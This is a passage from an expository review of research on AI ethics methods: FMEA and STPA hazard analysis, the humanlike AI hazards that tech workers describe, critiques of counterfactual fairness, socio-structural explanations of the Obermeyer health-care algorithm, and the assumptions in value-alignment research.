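*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports what people who manage ethical risks in industry thought of the two methods. Shalaleh Rismani of McGill University interviewed 30 of them at six companies between June and August 2022. Smart is the third of the paper's seven authors.

The interviewees had no common definition of an ethical risk. Some meant harm to users, while others meant a breach of company principles or human rights. They typically began by brainstorming harms and reading about similar products, and engineers then tested the model. After a product launched, they had no rigorous way to discover harms and relied on reports from users, journalists or outside auditors.

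The interviewees faced obstacles much like those Ali and colleagues later described. Product launches came first, and ethics staff often could not insist on changes. Interviewees also lacked time to build good test data, and some worried that a mostly American team would miss what mattered elsewhere. One manager described teams that had no guidance on how fair was fair enough and feared liability if they guessed wrong.

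Rismani explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, then discussed it for ten. The interviewees liked the structure that both would bring, but they had doubts:

- FMEA can ignore the people around a product, and nobody knows how to divide a large model into separate functions.
- STPA includes people, but an ethicist warned that its diagrams would replace social life with crude proxies.
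- Both methods seemed hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single deployment context.
- Companies would have to change a great deal. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at".

Another researcher had said that nobody can tell whether ethical risks in general are 10% or 90% likely. This is a serious problem for FMEA, which multiplies the occurrence score by the other scores.

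The interviews are good evidence that practitioners wanted more structure but weak evidence for the methods, since the interviewees had no expertise in safety engineering and were giving first impressions. An earlier study of eight practitioners by Nikolas Martelaro and colleagues had concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. Rismani and colleagues also accept that neither method can determine whether a product should exist. They say that analysing software that classifies people by gender might make it slightly safer, but would not answer the objection that this judgement should not be automated.

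### A trial on text-to-image models

Some interviewees had wanted to see STPA work before they took it up. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, tried both methods on software that makes pictures from written descriptions. (Smart is again third author.) They held workshops with 15 artists who used such software and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated it. They then applied FMEA and STPA to three parts of its development and use:

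| What they analysed | FMEA: failure modes | STPA: unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters in a product | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker's use of the product | 11 | 9 |

Twelve of the 22 failure modes in data preparation had clear social or ethical implications. In one, a filter that removes non-English text might also remove English words that are new or used only by some social groups. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the finished model might be unable to draw what artists from those groups ask for. Rismani and colleagues knew of no earlier public discussion of this problem.

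Both methods identified a problem with the language filter, but STPA also found one between two teams. The staff who set ethical requirements might not tell the product team what to filter until it was too late to build the filter. An FMEA of the filtering steps is unlikely to reveal this because those steps don't include communication between the teams.

The STPA analysis of the combined product covered one filter that checks the user's words and another that checks the finished picture. It suggested that the product team might never see the picture filter's results, and so might set the model's limits wrongly.

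For the last analysis, the researchers imagined a filmmaker using the product to sketch storyboards for a client. Using FMEA, they found that the filmmaker might be unable to write prompts in their native language, or might choose a picture that harms a particular audience. Using STPA, they also considered the client, who might explain the requirements too late. Many of these failures are ordinary frustrations, but Rismani and colleagues point out that they become ethical problems when they fall on one group, for example if the product cannot depict ideas from an artist's culture.

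A tester who typed new slang into the finished model might notice bad pictures but would not learn that a filter had removed the words from the training data. Similarly, testing the model might reveal harmful pictures but not the late message that let them through. These examples are the two papers' best argument for looking beyond the model, because they identify causes that a company could fix.

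These are only possible failures, because the researchers assumed how the teams were organised and did not show that any of the failures had happened at a real company. Rismani led the analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each use of a method, with comments from three co-authors. None of the authors had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They did not run model-only tests on the same product or ask another group to spend the same hours brainstorming without FMEA or STPA, so the study can't show how much the methods added to what thoughtful people would have found anyway. The paper's examples omit the FMEA scores, so readers cannot see which failures the researchers considered most urgent.

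### Later uses

Other researchers have since used both methods on AI. In their 2024 guideline, Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to a sepsis warning for premature babies, automated insulin dosing and text-to-image software. They found that its steps carried over but needed adapting, partly because people disagree about which effects of AI are harmful, whereas everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published safety argument for advanced AI and found that it could identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cautions that no such method can guarantee finding every hazard.

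*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposed an "AI-FMEA" that covers organisational failures, such as confusion over whom to alert, as well as faults in data and models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to STPA is its cost rather than doubt about its value, and describes a tool that uses a language model to help with the analysis. The tool's developers then ran STPA on the tool itself and found, among other hazards, that it might email a report before anyone had resolved its errors.

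None of these projects appears to have compared teams that used FMEA or STPA with teams that only tested the model. Incident reports could provide another check by showing whether predicted failures later occurred. But *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which studied real incidents, relied on public information and could not examine the components or control actions involved. A company could make the comparison more easily with its own records.

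### Humanlike AI as a hazard

Smart returned to hazards with three Google colleagues. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, a paper in the proceedings of the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, report seven focus groups with 30 American technology workers. The workers described six hazards of AI that seems human:

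- extra work for the people who have to manage it;
- too much trust in its answers;
- fake content that people believe;
- worse products and weaker human relationships;
- unequal understanding of AI among users;
- the replacement of workers.

One policy analyst left a job because forged identity documents were arriving faster than the company could handle them. A researcher who interviews users said she now had to prove she was a person.

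Díaz and colleagues distinguish humanlike features from anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in things. They class anthropomorphism as a hazard rather than a harm because it can help people use a product as well as mislead them. Humanlike features can also be dangerous without anthropomorphism. For example, a forged passport may fool a clerk who doesn't see AI as human. A developer who measured only whether users thought a chatbot was like a person would miss that danger.

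Workers in different jobs noticed different problems. Of 35 remarks about abuse and fraud, 27 came from policy workers, although only three of the 30 participants were policy analysts. Engineers talked more about accuracy. Díaz and colleagues did not design the groups for systematic comparison, and with about one session per job, a single lively conversation could account for much of the difference. The discussions took place in October and November 2023 and concerned much weaker chatbots than those of 2026. If the pattern is real, though, it matters for evaluation, because engineers write most of the tests and may never hear about the frauds that policy analysts see every day.

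## Social explanations and the critique of value alignment, 2024 to 2026

Researchers who suspect that a model discriminates often ask whether it would have treated a person differently if that person had been of another race. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that this question may not have a coherent answer.

Their main target is a definition that Kusner and colleagues put forward in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). It relies on a causal model, a set of equations for how some facts about a person affect others. Take someone of race a whose other recorded facts are x. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair to that person if

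P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

for every possible result y and every other race a′. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would get if the causal model set their race to a′.

Kasirzadeh and Smart use the example of Nora, a Latina applicant whom a school rejects. Suppose the causal model subtracts four points from Latina applicants' scores on the law school entrance exam to represent the effects of discrimination, and Nora scored 156. The analyst calculates that Nora would have scored 160 if she were white, reruns the predictor with that score and checks whether the result changes.

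Kasirzadeh and Smart describe counterfactual fairness as changing a person's race and keeping everything else the same. That description fits a cruder test, in which a developer edits only the race field in a record. Counterfactual fairness allows Nora's score to change too, and holds fixed only the facts that race does not affect. But someone has to know which facts those are, and Kasirzadeh and Smart also doubt that anyone can say what it would mean for Nora not to be Latina.

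Kasirzadeh and Smart consider three theories of race. Sceptics think races do not exist, so an analyst would have nothing to change. Social constructivists think that history and unequal power created racial categories, and it is hard to see how an analyst could undo that for one applicant while leaving her society as it is. The method therefore seems to need the third theory, that race is a biological trait, which Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as scientifically outdated.

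Kasirzadeh and Smart also point out that an analyst could imagine many different Noras. One white Nora might have grown up on the same street with the same family income, while another might have grown up where white families more typically live. The verdict can depend on which one the analyst considers most similar to the real Nora. Kasirzadeh and Smart list ten kinds of assumption that a team should state before using counterfactuals, such as whom it consulted about what race is and what it loses by turning race into a variable. They do not conclude that researchers should give up counterfactuals.

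Kusner and colleagues had already answered part of this by noting that experimenters can change the names on job applications, which changes the race that employers perceive. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no universally agreed perception of race, but the experiment only requires that employers react to names. Its real limit is that it can't show how race affected the applicant's schooling. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) is harsher, and dismisses as a "zombie" the argument that race cannot be a cause because nobody could change all its aspects at once.

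Other researchers have worked around the problem. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) leaves race out of its analysis and cites Kasirzadeh and Smart among the reasons. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) lets a complainant's other attributes change along with the protected one before looking for people to compare with the complainant. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) reviews proposals to study things that are easier to change, such as education or socioeconomic status.

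### Explanations outside the model

In 2024 Smart and Kasirzadeh turned to how people explain a model's output. They begin with model-centric explanations, which refer only to the model's inputs, outputs and inner workings. A local explanation covers one decision. For example, a loan applicant might learn that an extra $5,000 of income would have secured the loan. A global explanation describes the model's average behaviour, such as how a predicted house price rises with floor area. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a neural network compute.

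These methods have known faults. Small changes to the input can alter an explanation, two methods can give different reasons for the same decision, and nobody can guarantee that an explanation produced after a decision matches what the model did. Better methods might fix these faults, but Smart and Kasirzadeh mainly argue that even a perfect account of the model would stop at the abstraction boundary around it, and that the most important causes sometimes lie outside that boundary.

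Smart and Atoosa Kasirzadeh propose socio-structural explanations, which account for a model's output partly through social structures. Following the philosopher Iris Marion Young, they take these structures to be the rules, routines, resources and physical surroundings that people find already in place, and that open some options to them and close others.

Their simplest example comes from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give a class of 50 one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A, and someone explains that she wrote an original and thoughtful exam. That can't be the whole reason, because if five students had done the same, four of them would still have missed out. Mary got the A because her exam was the best and because the teacher had allowed only one A. The quality of her exam explains why she got it rather than a classmate. Explaining why the other 49 students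 did not get an A requires mentioning the curve, however well one understands each exam.

Smart and Kasirzadeh apply this to an imaginary hiring model that takes 0.1 off a candidate's score for each year of a career gap. In their example 40% of the women have gaps, averaging 2.5 years, and 10% of the men have gaps, averaging one year. The average penalty is therefore 0.4 × 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 for women and 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for men. A model-centric explanation would reveal the penalty. To explain why it falls ten times as heavily on women, one has to look at who is expected to raise children. Three of the four remedies they suggest, though, are changes to the model or its training data. (The fourth is to have a person review candidates whom the model marks down for gaps.)

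### The health-care algorithm

Their real case is the health-care tool that Martin and colleagues used as an example in 2020. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a programme that offered extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. It automatically selected patients in the top 3% for enrolment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

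The tool did not use race, and it predicted costs as its makers intended. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. This was an allocative harm because Black patients missed out on care. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until the gap in illness closed, the Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

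The researchers then trained three new models in the same way to predict three different things. They compared the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%:

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Using a target that combined health with cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

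Doctors did little to correct the tool. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random among those with similar scores. Choosing the sickest patients within each band of scores would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

### What the social explanation adds

Smart and Kasirzadeh argue that a model-centric explanation would have pointed to cost but missed the long history of racial inequality in health care that makes cost misleading.

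Obermeyer and colleagues had already said much the same without a theory of socio-structural explanation. They found the bias by comparing the model's outputs with medical records, and reduced it by changing what the model was trained to predict, even though the health system stayed as unequal as before. On this reading, the case supports better tests of models.

The best reply is that the tool looked fair when tested against cost, so someone first had to suspect that cost was the wrong thing to predict. The researchers used their knowledge of society to decide which test to run. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable measure, but that cost fails as a measure of need because people have unequal access to care.

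Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, show how much a test can detect from data alone. From a sample of 1,024 patients, they estimated how many examples a small neural network would need to learn the patterns in each racial group. Among patients at high risk of high total costs, the estimates for Black and white patients differed by a factor of about 1.4, suggesting that the label selected different kinds of patient. Among those at high risk of chronic illness, the estimates didn't clearly differ. The method flagged cost as a suspect target, but it needed patients' race and a list of alternative targets, and the right answer was already known. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that it can't confirm a cause such as poor access to care unless the data cover access.

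Social knowledge matters less for explaining a decision to the person it affects. A patient who learns that higher medical bills would have got her into the programme has a correct explanation, but it gives her no reason to suspect that bills are a poor guide to illness. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) treat the gap between cost and need as bearing on whether anyone should use the model at all, a question they leave to developers and institutions. For individuals, they suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions.

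Smart and Kasirzadeh say that good socio-structural explanations require sociological expertise, but they give no procedure for choosing between rival ones. Obermeyer and colleagues mention at least two for the gap in spending. Poverty can keep insured patients from using care, for example if they lack transport or can't leave work. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination or mistrust. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black. The first explanation would support paying for transport, and the second would support changing who provides care. Part of the gap may need neither explanation, since it shrinks from $1,801 to $1,144 when researchers compare patients with the same specific illnesses rather than the same number of illnesses.

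A developer can replace cost with a measure of health without settling these questions, but a health system that wants to close the gap itself has to settle at least some of them. The 2024 paper appears to have received no detailed published reply. Some related work, including *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025), is meant to make structural claims easier to test.

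### Preferences as a proxy for values

Researchers who work on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, also rely on a proxy. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model. Developers fit a reward r to each answer so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

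and then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards.

If 60% of raters prefer A, the fitted difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training pushes the model towards A. The difference would be the same if every rater were nearly indifferent or if the raters belonged to two communities with firmly opposed views, and it contains no information about why anyone chose A.

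In August 2026 Smart and colleagues published a study of what alignment researchers assume about values. They chose four influential "seed" papers and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by number of citations, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. The table gives some of the results and shows how often the two readers agreed.

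| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between readers |
|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% |
| Uses preferences in place of values | 82% | 85.5% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% |
| Does not say whose values to follow | 91% | 80.1% |
| Describes values in a "thin" way | 66% | 52.8% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51.0% |

Utility maximisation here means training a system to get the highest score on a numerical measure of what people want. A "thin" description of values treats them as something to calculate with, whereas a "thick" one describes what they mean in a particular society.

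Smart and colleagues conclude that the field has adopted a theory from economics without defending it. In that theory, people have stable preferences, reveal them through their choices and try to maximise a single quantity. They contrast this theory with work in anthropology, especially David Graeber's, which treats values as part of a shared way of life.

### How far to trust the count

The choice of seeds makes some of these results almost inevitable. All four seed papers helped establish training on human preferences, so the papers that cite them are likely to use preferences too. Smart and colleagues say that the figure for utility maximisation is unsurprising, since it is built into the method. A sample that started from moral philosophy or research on social norms might look quite different. Sorting by citations also favours older papers, and no paper published after 2024 could enter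 the sample.

The paper's text gives an overall agreement rate of around 85% between the two readers, but the 15 rates in its table average about 70%. The readers agreed only about half the time on thin versus thick values and on static versus dynamic ones, so those two findings are weak. Even the headline figure is shaky, because the readers agreed on 75% of papers and would have agreed on about 67% if each had labelled a random 79% as lacking a definition. The finding about preferences is more reliable, because agreement was well above chance.

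In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers from a broader search that ended in November 2023. They found that definitions of value alignment varied, were often shallow and were sometimes missing. This supports the complaint about vagueness, although they looked at definitions of "value alignment" rather than "values" and did not count how many papers lacked one. But they also found that researchers regularly discussed how values change and how to combine different people's values, so the neglect of these questions may be more typical of preference-based training than of the whole field.

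A researcher can use a reward score without committing to a theory of human nature. An engineer can treat the score as a convenient summary, much as a teacher can give marks without believing that learning is a single quantity. One of the seed papers, on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, said openly that it aligned the model to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers", not to human values in general. The stronger criticism is a practical one, that companies tend to drop such caveats when they sell products as "aligned". Smart and colleagues say that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for its archives because of the company's claims about alignment, which nobody had independently evaluated.

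### When models do the rating

The study is most relevant to evaluation in its discussion of language models replacing human raters. Some of the 94 papers use a model to choose the better of two answers, both in training and in testing, because people are slow, expensive or inconsistent. Smart and colleagues call this "alignment without humans", and worry that this practice removes one of the few points at which people could object to the values a system is learning.

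If developers train the judging model on the same narrow set of preferences as the model it judges, a high score may show only that the two models agree. The test leaves out the people affected by the system and the context in which it is deployed. Model raters can, however, apply a written standard to far more answers than people could read, and researchers can check a sample of their judgements against those of people. Smart and colleagues did not measure how often model raters and people disagree, so their study does not show how large the problem is. Using human raters does not guarantee a broad range of preferences either. Papers that gave the number of raters usually reported fewer than 100, although one project used 13,000.

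AI companies have since done more to state values and consult the public. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people to rank answers to contested questions. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and changed some passages in the document. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which discusses honesty and other values at length and gives reasons for them. It is hard to say that either document leaves values undefined.

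Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who try to make AI systems serve people with different values, have also gathered broader evidence. For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models.

Smart and colleagues argue that even pluralistic alignment keeps the economic framework. That fairly describes the OpenAI survey and the five-country study, since both asked people to choose between answers. It fits Anthropic's constitution less well, because the company sets out principles in prose instead of inferring them from choices. But Anthropic wrote the constitution itself, and OpenAI decided which of the public's suggestions to accept.
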